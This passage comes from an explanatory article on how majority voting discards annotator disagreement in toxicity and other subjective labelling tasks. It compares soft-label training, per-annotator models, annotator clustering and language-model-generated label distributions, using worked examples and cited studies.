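The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group, so many Black annotators must have matched the majority better than many White annotators did. The significance test also appears to use about 2,390 scores, although the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and Prabhakaran and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their evidence that voting represents individuals unevenly is much stronger than their evidence that it represents groups unevenly. A gap of 0.05 in one dataset is not enough to support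 the stronger claim by Munir and colleagues that majority voting is a primary site of demographic discrimination.

### Opposite labels for the same text

Majority voting can also make a dataset's labels inconsistent when each annotator is consistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe two similar sentences that contain the same phrase and are labelled by different groups of annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive, and most of the second do not. Majority voting then marks one sentence as hate speech and the other as harmless, even if every annotator would have given both the same label.

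Suppose that comments 2 and 3 are nearly identical, and that the team has each of them labelled by three people chosen at random from A to E. If everyone answers as in the table, each comment has a 0.3 probability of being labelled toxic, because the trio must include both D and E. The two comments therefore get opposite labels with probability

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The annotators' separate answers follow two simple and perfectly consistent standards. Merging the answers hides this, so someone who saw only the merged labels would find a contradiction and might well blame careless work.

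Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, found contradictions of this kind in a collection of about 100,000 tweets. More than 10 percent were retweets, and most of these had inconsistent labels. One pair of identical tweets was labelled "hate" and "normal", and another "normal" and "abusive". They suspect that different people labelled the copies, but they could not check. The same people may instead have changed their minds, which happens often enough in other datasets to explain some of the contradictions.

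Larger panels contradict each other less often. If 40 percent of a large pool of annotators would call a comment toxic, two panels of five contradict each other about 43 percent of the time, and two panels of 100 about 4 percent of the time. The contradictions disappear if the same people label everything and apply their standards consistently, because identical texts then get identical votes. A clear written rule should also reduce contradictions by making annotators' judgments more alike.

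### Learning from merged examples

Contradictory labels should make a task harder to learn. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dataset in which annotators answer according to their politics. Mostly Democratic panels label some items and mostly Republican panels label others. The merged labels mix the two viewpoints, and a model can't learn that politics explains the difference because the dataset doesn't record the annotators' politics.

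They tested the idea with language models that learned from 45 labelled posts in their prompts, without further training. The labels described the emotions or moral themes in each post. The researchers kept the posts and their order fixed and changed only the labels, using either one annotator's or the merged ones. Each model then labelled new posts, and the researchers compared its answers with labels from the same source as the examples.

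Across six models and two datasets, the merged labels ranked in the bottom half in 11 of 12 comparisons with the labels of five or six individual annotators. Chochlakis and colleagues also measured how each model answered when they shuffled the labels among the examples, so that it had to rely on what it had already learned. Examples with merged labels improved on this baseline less than examples with most individuals' labels did. The researchers conclude that the models treated the merged labels largely as noise and relied on their earlier learning instead.

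The researchers also looked at an annotator who was unusually ready to choose "authority", often because a post mentioned an authority figure. If models learn from consistent examples, they should pick up this habit. Their scores for "authority" rose in 11 of 12 tests. But scores for "equality", where the researchers had seen no clear pattern, also rose in nine of the 12, although most of these rises were within the range of chance. The annotator's examples also contained more cases of "authority", which may have made the label easier to learn.

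Other evidence suggests that merging is only part of the explanation. A smaller model trained in the usual way on the merged labels did better than all the language models, so those labels must contain a learnable pattern. Each group of annotators shared only 71 or 100 test posts. The language models were also old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer ones may cope better with inconsistent examples.

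Bazaid and Zubiaga's study offers a rough comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave it eight comments with one annotator's labels and asked it to answer as that person would. Compared with a prompt containing majority labels, this brought its answers closer to the individual annotators' labels on the Saudi and Egyptian comments but further from them on the Moroccan ones. Eight examples may be too few to convey someone's standard. Within each dialect, the same three people labelled every comment, so the majority labels didn't have the contradictions that arise when different people label different comments.

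### Shared views and random error

If disagreement came only from random mistakes, it would be unrelated to annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about their identity and beliefs, including a standard questionnaire on racist beliefs.

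Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative participants (correlation −0.44). Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. A dataset that recorded annotators' race but not their beliefs would miss most of this pattern.

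The results for African American English were much weaker. Participants with more racist beliefs rated these posts as more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Black and white participants' ratings did not differ significantly.

Fifteen posts are too few to represent a dataset, so Sap and colleagues ran another study with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. These effects were modest, and annotators' race again made no significant difference to ratings of posts in the dialect.

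These studies show that some disagreement about toxicity is systematic, but not that annotators who disagree systematically should always be followed. If annotators with racist beliefs consistently rate anti-Black posts as harmless, their answers are predictable, but a platform with a rule against racism would still have good reason to overrule them. Keeping their labels helps the team see what it is overruling and notice if such annotators form the majority.

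### When the lost information would change a decision

Suppose that a platform has to leave comment 2 up or remove it. Each person who finds the comment harmless is wronged if the platform removes it, at a cost of 1. Each person who finds it toxic is wronged if the platform leaves it up, at a cost of *c*. If a share *s* of users find it toxic, removing it costs less when *c* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or

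*s* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the threshold is one half. The platform should then follow the majority, and knowing that the vote was 3–2 would not change its choice. If leaving a toxic comment up is twice as bad, the threshold falls to one third. The platform should then remove comments 2 and 3, which have shares of 0.4, and keep comment 4, but all three have the single label 0. The shares would also matter if the platform wanted to send disputed comments to a human moderator.

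Whether a disagreement affects the outcome depends on how the label is used. In HateXplain, 42.6 percent of the disputed test posts had votes for "hateful" and "offensive" but none for "normal". A platform that removes both kinds of post would remove all of these, whichever of the two labels they were given. But if a platform bans users for hate speech and only hides offensive posts, the label would determine whether the user is banned.

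Who dissented matters in fewer cases. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that it matters when a comment attacks a particular group, because members of that group are most affected and probably know most about the harm. If D and E belonged to the group that comment 2 attacked, a team might reasonably decide the case differently. The team would then need a rule for giving some annotators' labels more weight, and a good reason for adopting it.

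### When the outvoted answers were wrong

For tasks with a clear right answer, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein accept the usual reasoning that if nearly everyone agrees on a label, the few who disagree were probably not paying attention. *Minority Reports* (2025) gives the example of annotators labelling images from car cameras, who have to tell pedestrians from motorcyclists by whether a person has both feet on the ground or on a vehicle. An annotator who calls a motorcyclist a pedestrian has most likely misread the image, so the team loses little by storing the majority label.

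For offensive language, Muhumuza and colleagues tried to rule out careless reading. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This ratio was at least 0.3 for 73.1 percent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

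This makes it less likely that the annotators had overlooked part of the post. But the test is lenient. Two people who each highlight five words pass if three of the words match, and anyone skimming a post would probably notice a slur. Highlights overlapped no more among annotators who agreed on the label than among those who disagreed. Someone could also highlight the right words and still misunderstand the difference between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a 2–1 vote may still come from one person misreading the post.

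The Arabic study has better evidence against carelessness. Its annotators gave the expected answer on 98.3 percent of 450 control comments, and on average they repeated their earlier answer on 93.4 percent of the 96 comments they saw twice. Judging by the vote counts, two annotators of the same dialect disagreed on about 23 percent of comments. If annotators contradicted themselves only 7 percent of the time, their inconsistency could account for less than a third of that disagreement. The control comments were clear cases, though, and annotators may be less consistent on borderline ones.

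### Merging or recruitment

A group's view can be missing from the final labels because the team recruited too few of its members or because they were outvoted. Keeping every label solves only the second problem. In Sap and colleagues' larger pool of participants, 13 percent were Black. If panels of five were drawn at random from such a pool, about half would have no Black member, and fewer than 2 percent would have a Black majority.

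Better recruitment alone doesn't stop a majority vote from discarding minority views. In the study with 571 posts, every panel of six had two Black annotators. If both objected to a post and the other four did not, a majority vote would have recorded no objection. The same happens with a perfectly representative panel whenever a minority of the population holds a different view. To record that view, the team has to recruit the people who hold it and keep their answers.

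Fleisig, Abebe and Klein attribute the racial gap that Prabhakaran and colleagues report to the small number of Black people in typical annotation pools. This is plausible because a larger group has more influence on the majority label and so tends to agree with it more. A team could check by drawing equal numbers of Black and White annotators from the existing data, recomputing the majority label, and measuring whether the gap closes, but only if it has each annotator's labels and background information. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing both where it is responsible to do so, and describing how annotators were recruited and assigned items.

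Even a unanimous vote depends on who was asked. Each dialect in the Arabic study had three annotators, two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31. If 30 percent of a community would call a comment sexist, three people drawn at random from it would all answer "not sexist" about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Some of the religious advice that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged may therefore be more disputed among Arabic speakers than it was among the three annotators.

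## Training on the spread of answers

Two of the five annotators called comment 2 toxic. If a team has kept this share, it can train a model to predict 0.4 for the comment instead of "not toxic". This takes little extra work, because a classifier already outputs a probability and the usual penalty for wrong predictions also works with shares.

### The loss for a soft label

That penalty, or loss, is *cross-entropy*. If *s* is the share of annotators who answered "toxic" and *q* is the model's predicted probability of "toxic", the loss for one comment is

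−*s* × ln *q* − (1 − *s*) × ln (1 − *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a single label, *s* is 0 or 1 and one of the two terms disappears. The majority label for comment 2 is 0, which leaves −ln (1 − *q*), and this keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0. With the soft label, both terms remain.

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with the single label 0 | Loss with the soft label 0.4 |
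|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The slope of the loss is (*q* − *s*) / (*q* × (1 − *q*)), which is negative when the prediction is below the share and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at 0.4. A prediction of 0.01 has almost no loss when scored against the majority label, but the highest loss in the table when scored against the soft label.

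Even the best prediction has a loss of 0.67, because the annotators disagree and no single probability can match all their answers. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the loss into the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is fixed, and the KL divergence between the annotators' shares and the prediction, which training can reduce. For a prediction of 0.1, the loss of 0.98 is the sum of 0.67 from the entropy and 0.31 from the divergence. A model trained on soft labels may therefore have a higher loss than one trained on single labels and still be the better model.

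### Training on each answer separately

Instead of computing shares, the team can include comment 2 in the training data five times, three times labelled 0 and twice labelled 1, without identifying the annotators. The total loss is 3 × −ln (1 − *q*) + 2 × −ln *q*. This is five times the soft-label loss, so it is also smallest at *q* = 0.4.

The two methods can differ when some comments have more answers than others. Suppose the model must give the same prediction for two very similar comments, the first called toxic by two of five annotators and the second by 16 of 20. With soft labels, each comment counts once and the best prediction is the average of 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.6. With separate answers, the second comment counts four times as much as the first and the best prediction is 18/25, or 0.72. Dividing each answer's loss by the number of answers for that comment removes the difference.

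Counting every answer makes sense if the number of annotators was arbitrary, because a larger panel provides more evidence. It makes less sense if the team asked for extra opinions only on disputed comments, because those comments would then have more influence than their number in the dataset warrants.

Another option is to draw one answer at random for each item on each pass through the dataset. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved that this has the same expected loss as the soft label. Comment 2 would have the label 1 in about 40 percent of passes, and the adjustments would average out to those from a target of 0.4. Individual adjustments vary more, especially for disputed items. The labels have to be redrawn on each pass, though. When the researchers kept the same drawn labels for 50 passes in an image-labelling experiment, the loss against the annotators'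 shares rose from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because the model had time to learn the arbitrary labels.

### When using every answer helps

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out mathematically what a model loses when it learns from majority votes. In their basic setting, every item is a list of numbers, such as measurements of a text or image. Multiplying these numbers by a list of weights and adding the results gives the item a score. Each annotator independently answers "toxic" with probability

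1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, and a score of −0.4 gives about 40 percent, as for comment 2. The model has to recover the weights. Their relative sizes determine which comments have positive scores and so count as toxic, while their overall size determines how confident the predictions are. Doubling every weight would leave the classifications unchanged but lower a prediction of 40 percent to 31 percent.

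Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the weights from *n* items with *m* annotators each. Both fit a logistic regression by minimising cross-entropy, one using all *n* × *m* answers and the other using only the *n* majority labels.

| | All answers | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, if the assumed formula is right | Correct | Too high, with weights inflated roughly in proportion to √*m* |
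| Variance of the relative weights, if the formula is right | Falls like 1/*m* | Falls like 1/√*m* |
| Variance of the relative weights, if the formula is wrong | Stops falling as *m* grows | Still falls like 1/√*m* |

These results hold for items whose features follow a normal distribution, as the number of items becomes large. Apart from constant factors, going from one annotator per item to 25 divides the variance by 25 if the model uses all the answers and the formula is right, but only by 5 if it uses majority labels. This is because a large panel almost always reaches the expected majority on an item with a clearly positive or negative score, so the label provides little information about the exact weights. With *m* annotators per item, only items with scores within about 1/√*m* of zero are informative, and they make up about 1/√*m* of the dataset.

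Suppose that 60 percent of annotators would call each of a large set of similar comments toxic. If the team labels each comment by a majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators, 68 percent of the labels will be "toxic", so a flexible model learns to predict a probability of about 0.68. With panels of 101, it learns to predict about 0.98. The larger, more expensive panel therefore makes the model more overconfident, moving its prediction further from the 60 percent of annotators who would call the comment toxic.

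A prediction of 0.98 correctly estimates how often the majority of a 101-person panel would vote "toxic", but it is wrong as an estimate of the share of people who would object. A platform that wants to follow the majority may need only the first estimate. Cheng and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the underlying probabilities from majority labels without also knowing how many annotators voted and how their probability of answering "toxic" depends on the score.

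The last row of the table shows why a team might prefer majority voting. Suppose annotators sometimes answer at random, so that only 90 percent of them label even the plainest insult "toxic", while the formula assumes that this share can approach 100 percent. Training on every answer then leaves an error that shrinks with more items but not with more annotators per item. The majority vote depends less on the exact percentages, because 90 percent and 99 percent usually produce the same majority. Cheng and colleagues also showed that a team can regain the faster rate by estimating each annotator's reliability first and using those estimates when training on all the answers, provided that the estimates converge on the right values.

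Their theory allows annotators to differ in reliability, but it assumes that each annotator is more likely than not to give the same answer as the others on any given item. This excludes an important kind of disagreement, in which D and E might find comments 2 and 3 toxic every time while A, B and C never do. The theory's results about accuracy therefore don't show which method is better when annotators have different standards.

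### Random error and informative disagreement

Wei and colleagues studied the same choice under a different assumption, that every item has a true label and annotators get it wrong at rates that depend on that label but on nothing else about the item. Merging each item's labels into one removes some of the errors but gives the model less data than keeping the labels separate.

If three annotators are each wrong 40 percent of the time, their majority is still wrong 35 percent of the time, so merging their labels achieves little. If 15 annotators are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than half a percent of the time. This is why they prefer separate labels when annotators make many errors or each item has few annotators. Their mathematical argument compares upper limits on how badly each method can do, which may not match how the methods perform on a particular dataset.

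Cheng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about noise. In their theory, keeping answers separate has the largest advantage over majority voting when most items are easy, and almost none when most are close to a 50–50 split. The two results differ because disagreement means something different in each. Cheng and colleagues take a 3–2 vote to suggest that the item is close to the boundary between toxic and harmless, information that merging discards, while Wei and colleagues take it to mean only that some annotators made mistakes, so merging loses nothing if a large panel can outvote them. A team should therefore work out why its annotators disagree before applying either rule.

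Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each labelled by 39 people. Using all the answers gave better classifications than using the majority answer. It also gave better-calibrated predictions, with stated probabilities closer to the observed shares. The two methods differed little on a larger image collection because annotators were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the pictures. They differed clearly when the researchers kept only 441 pictures on which at most 90 percent of annotators agreed.

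In another test, they used neural networks as simulated annotators, so that they knew the correct labels and the exact labelling process. Training on every answer worked better than training on labels from a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method or GLAD. For both of those reliability models, training on the estimated probabilities also worked better than training on the most likely labels. But such a probability measures how likely a label is to be correct, not the share of annotators who chose it. In the earlier example, the estimated probability that comment 2 was toxic was about 2 percent, although 40 percent of the annotators had called it toxic.

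### Experiments with people's answers

Peterson and colleagues released the larger image collection, CIFAR-10H, in 2019. It has about 50 answers for each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* recounts that training on the share of answers each label received made image classifiers more robust and better calibrated.

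In 2021, Fornaciari and colleagues used soft labels as an auxiliary task. One network predicts both the single label and the soft label from the same internal values, and it trains on the sum of the two losses. The share of annotators who chose each label therefore influences what the network learns, but a team can still use its single-label prediction as usual.

A model trained on newly collected answers might improve only because those answers correct old labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the benefit of training on the spread of answers. They recruited 480 people to look at images of digits, some handwritten and some computer-generated blends of two digits. About six people annotated each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In one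 version of the soft labels, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes", so someone torn between 1 and 7 could contribute to both.

The new majority differed from the original label on about 3 percent of the handwritten digits and 33 percent of the generated ones. The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and tested all of them against the new majority. On generated digits that everyone read the same way, replacing the original labels with the new majority raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On the disputed generated digits, the new majority labels raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, and soft labels added another 4 to 6. The gains on handwritten digits were smaller.

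The soft labels improved the predicted shares more consistently. On disputed digits, they reduced the divergence from people's answers by a third to 60 percent compared with majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six good answers per image can be enough for a useful gain, but caution that results from digits and small networks may not apply to harder tasks.

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, a set of requests rated for politeness, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to include many disputed ones. Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8 to 55.3 percent and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. On all three, they reduced the divergence between the models' predictions and the annotators' shares. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32 percent, but their results for each dataset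 give reductions of 32 percent for the pictures, 16 percent for politeness and 13 percent for ChaosNLI, an average of about 20 percent.

Some of this improvement could come just from making the model less confident. A simple way to do that is *label smoothing*, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the chosen label to the others. With three possible labels, every target might become 0.8 for the majority answer and 0.1 for each of the others, whether the vote was 100–0 or 51–49.

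*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* tested five strengths of smoothing on ChaosNLI. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing and 0.64 with soft labels. Smoothing brought the predicted shares closer to people's answers on average, but it gave the model no information about which items people disagree on. The advantage of soft labels remained when the model was trained on 80 annotators' answers and tested on those of the other 20.

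The ChaosNLI experiment also shows that a model's calibration depends on the labels it is measured against. Against majority labels, the model trained on soft labels had an average calibration error of 0.098, compared with 0.036 for the model trained on majority labels. Against the annotators' shares, the soft-label model's error was 0.031, compared with 0.090 for the majority-label model. As with the panels of 101, each model had learned to predict what its training labels represented.

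Ratings on a scale need a further adjustment, because ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the answers. If everyone rates two sentences 0 out of 5 for similarity, a model that puts most of its probability on 1 is penalised as heavily as one that puts it on 5. In *Beyond Averages*, Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025) trained a model on the spread of such ratings, using a loss that accounts for the distance between ratings. After they adjusted the model's confidence, it performed best overall, with a notable advantage on the most ambiguous pairs.

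### Taking the spread from a language model

Collecting even six answers per item is expensive, so some teams use a language model instead. They can ask it for an answer many times and count the results, or have it output a probability for each label. The first method measures how much the model's answers vary, which may differ from how much people's answers would vary. A model could label comment 2 harmless every time, even if people would disagree about it.

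In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 28 categories of emotion and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The distributions of the models' answers differed from people's by 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The models' uncertainty correlated with people's disagreement at only 0.20 to 0.24.

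A much smaller model trained on human labels did better (difference 0.30, correlation 0.47), although it may have seen some of the same comments in training. The language models matched people's answers best for emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst for those that depend on context, such as approval. Each comment had only three to five human answers, so even a perfect prediction of the wider population's shares would have differed from the recorded shares.

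Asking models for probabilities may work better. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. On 3,575 news sentences with five human labels each, Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities differed from the share of people who chose each label by 0.13 on the same kind of measure, half as much as its most likely labels did. The other two models improved similarly. The task had far fewer categories than the emotion study, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

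Wang and Li then used the models' output to estimate, for example, how the amount of opinion in news varies with an outlet's politics. The probabilities alone gave more accurate estimates than the single labels in only five of nine comparisons, but they did better in all nine when the researchers corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels. This was statistical analysis rather than classifier training, but it suggests that a language model's probabilities are more useful alongside some human answers than in place of all of them.

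More reasoning doesn't reliably help models predict annotators' disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models that had learned to reason from problems with checkable answers predicted disagreement worse when they reasoned, whereas models trained on human feedback predicted it better when asked to think step by step. One possible explanation is that practice on problems with one correct answer encourages a model to settle on a single answer.

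Some teams try to get varied answers from a model by giving it different roles. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested this with profiles of real experts, including their dissertations, and found that the answers varied little. Answers from different companies' models varied much more, and the majority answer was less accurate on the items where those models disagreed. Their disagreement can therefore help a team find difficult items, even if it doesn't give the right share for each answer.

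Language models seem to have the most trouble where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in the studies where people were more consistent, 13 models agreed with a human annotator about 89 percent of the time on clear texts and 66 percent on ambiguous ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicted the majority label would often disagree with a single annotator on a disputed text. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the shares of answers directly, using models' recommendations in a range of situations, and found the largest gaps where people were most divided.

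Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghost Annotator* that four small open models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had given, the models with seven or eight billion parameters were more confident than those with one or two billion. A classifier trained on these confident errors would learn an opinion that none of the annotators held.

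For now, it is safer to use language models to find items that people may disagree about and then pay several people to label those items. If the team also wants to train on the models' shares, it should first check them against human answers collected on a random sample.

### What a share cannot teach

Human shares are also imperfect targets, because a share from a few annotators can be far from the population's. If many comments resemble comment 2, the errors partly cancel out and the model can learn a reasonable average. But a model that memorises individual comments learns each panel's chance results.

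The number of annotators needed depends on what the model has to learn. On ChaosNLI, soft labels from three annotators gave 81 percent of the improvement in predicted shares that 100 annotators gave, but only 51 percent of the improvement in ranking items by disagreement. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. These experiments kept the number of items fixed, so they don't show whether labelling more items would be a better use of the money.

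Small panels also produce too many targets of exactly 0 or 1. A team can soften these by adding imaginary answers, as in the reliability calculation. Adding half an answer to each side changes the target for comment 4 from 0 to 0.5/6, or about 0.08, but changes the target for comment 2 only from 0.40 to 0.42. In the ChaosNLI experiment, a similar adjustment to labels from ten annotators brought the predicted shares almost as close to people's answers as labels from 100 annotators did, but it didn't significantly improve the ranking of items by disagreement.

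Soft labels also count careless answers as opinions. If C's answer to comment 5 was a slip, the target of 0.8 trains the model to predict that a fifth of people find the comment harmless. When there is a right answer, as with the radiologists' scans, the share of radiologists who see a tumour is not the probability that the patient has one.

A share also doesn't record who disagreed, so a model that correctly predicts 0.4 for comments 2 and 3 can't learn that D and E objected both times. If people who agree with D and E made up most of a platform's users, the right prediction for that platform would be well above 0.4, but the team couldn't calculate it from the shares. The team would need to train on answers linked to the people who gave them.

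## Predicting each annotator's answer

An annotator model takes a comment and an annotator's identifier and outputs the probability that the annotator would call the comment toxic. The team can use it to estimate what D would have answered for thousands of comments that D never labelled.

Each training example is now one comment paired with one annotator, so the table of five comments provides 25 examples. The loss for a pair is the same cross-entropy as for a soft label, with the annotator's own answer, 1 or 0, in place of the share. The total loss is the sum over all pairs that have an answer, so annotators don't have to label every comment. The main designs in the survey by Xu and Jurgens share this kind of loss and differ in how the predicted probability depends on the annotator. For comment 2, the best single prediction for all annotators would again be 0.4, with a total loss of 3.37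 over the five answers. The loss can approach zero if the prediction can differ between annotators, because it can then approach 1 for D and E and 0 for the others.

### An output layer for each annotator

The most obvious design is to train a separate model for each annotator, using only that person's answers. This is slow. It also wastes data, because D's model learns nothing from the comments that only A and B labelled.

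A design that needs less computation shares most of the network across annotators. A language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, which is the same for every annotator. Each annotator has their own output layer, a set of weights that turns this list into a probability for that person. When the training program processes D's answer to comment 2, it adjusts D's output layer and the shared network, but not A's output layer. All the answers therefore train the shared network to represent the text, while the output layers store the differences between annotators.

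In a simple version, the shared network gives each comment a toxicity score, and each output layer only adds an adjustment for its annotator. If the score and adjustment sum to t, the probability that the annotator calls the comment toxic is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Suppose comment 2 scores 0 and comment 5 scores 3, and A's adjustment is −2 and D's is +2. The model gives A a 12 percent chance of calling comment 2 toxic and D an 88 percent chance. For comment 5, the chances are 73 and 99 percent. Full output layers can also represent annotators who react to different things, such as one who objects mainly to slurs and another who objects mainly to threats.

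Davani and colleagues tested these designs with BERT, a very small language model by current standards. One of their datasets was the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not, and each post received about three answers. To predict the majority label, the researchers had the model predict all 18 annotators' answers and took the majority answer. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

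| Design | F1 for the majority label | F1 for individual answers | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on merged labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One joint output layer with a value for each annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| A separate output layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate output layers did best and added less than two minutes to the training time. Voting after training predicted the majority label better than voting before it because it produced fewer false alarms. Of the posts flagged by the model with separate output layers, 59 percent were hateful according to the majority, compared with 50 percent for the model trained on merged labels. But the merged-label model found 69 percent of the hateful posts, while the model with separate layers found 60 percent, so a platform that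 mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might still prefer merged labels.

The spread of the 18 predicted answers also matched annotators' real disagreement better than the merged-label model's confidence did. But Davani and colleagues also trained a network to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well, so predicting disagreement doesn't require modelling each annotator.

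Results were mixed on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotions by 82 annotators. Separate output layers improved predictions of the majority label for joy and sadness but made them worse for the other four emotions tested, and the ranges of scores from repeated runs largely overlapped. Many annotators had given too few labels. Twenty-nine had fewer than 1,000 in the training data, and six of those had fewer than 100. Since annotators marked fear in only 1.6 percent of cases on average, someone with 100 labels would have used it once or twice, which is hardly enough to train an output layer. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate layers predicted four of the six emotions better, though the ranges still overlapped.

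### Annotator vectors and clusters

BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, so an output layer that chooses between two answers has about 1,500 weights. Twenty answers from one person can't determine that many weights. Another design needs fewer weights per person. It gives each annotator a short list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and feeds it into a shared network together with the comment. The vector might contain only 16 numbers, which start random and change during training like any other weights.

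Annotators who answer alike tend to get similar vectors. If D and E agree on many comments and E then calls a new comment toxic, training on E's answer will usually raise the prediction for D too. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling, because it lies between making the same predictions for everybody and training a separate model for each person. They find that the most successful methods use some form of it, and that vectors make it practical to model thousands of annotators who have each given few labels. A new annotator has no vector, so the team has to collect some of that person's answers to fit one.

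Another way to share data is to group like-minded annotators and model each group. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this without any background information:

1. For each pair of annotators, they compute agreement on the items that both have labelled, using Cohen's kappa when each item gets one label.
2. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the annotators into clusters that agree as closely as possible. The number of clusters is usually three, the smallest number of answers that any item has.
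3. Each cluster's answers to an item become one label by majority vote, with an extra annotator to break ties.
4. The model learns to predict the label of each cluster, and a vote among the clusters gives the final answer.

In the table of five comments, kappa is 1 for the pairs A-B and D-E, 0.55 for A-C, 0.29 for A-D, and 0.12 for C-D. Two clusters would therefore group A, B and C together and D and E together. A and B would outvote C on comment 5, where C may have slipped, and the model would still learn that D and E object to comments 2 and 3. With three clusters, C would be alone, and the model would learn C's answer to comment 5 as a separate viewpoint even if it was a slip. The number of clusters thus affects which disagreements the model treats as mistakes.

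Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. In 25 of them, the same few people had labelled everything, so there was nothing to cluster. In 11 of the other 15, clustering annotators predicted the majority label better than modelling them individually, both with separate models and with separate output layers. One reason may be that annotators had contributed very unequally. Of the 11 people who labelled tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, one gave 7,982 answers and another gave 676.

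The comparison with merged labels is less convincing. In at least three of the 15 datasets, the model trained on merged labels scored almost exactly what it would have by giving every text the most common label, so its training had probably failed. One of the largest reported gains, from 23.5 to 71.8 on the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, is over one of these models. Belay and colleagues also scored all designs only against majority labels, so their results don't show how well the clusters preserve minority views.

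### Past answers in a prompt

A large language model can imitate an annotator without a dedicated layer or vector. Researchers put some of the annotator's past answers into the prompt, add a new item, and ask for the label that this person would give. Leonardelli and colleagues compared this approach with others in LeWiDi-2025, the third Learning With Disagreements competition. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. The table gives errors for the second task, where 0 means perfect predictions.

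| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Possible answers | Error of the best system | Error of always giving the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversations | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony on social media, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | Yes or no | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
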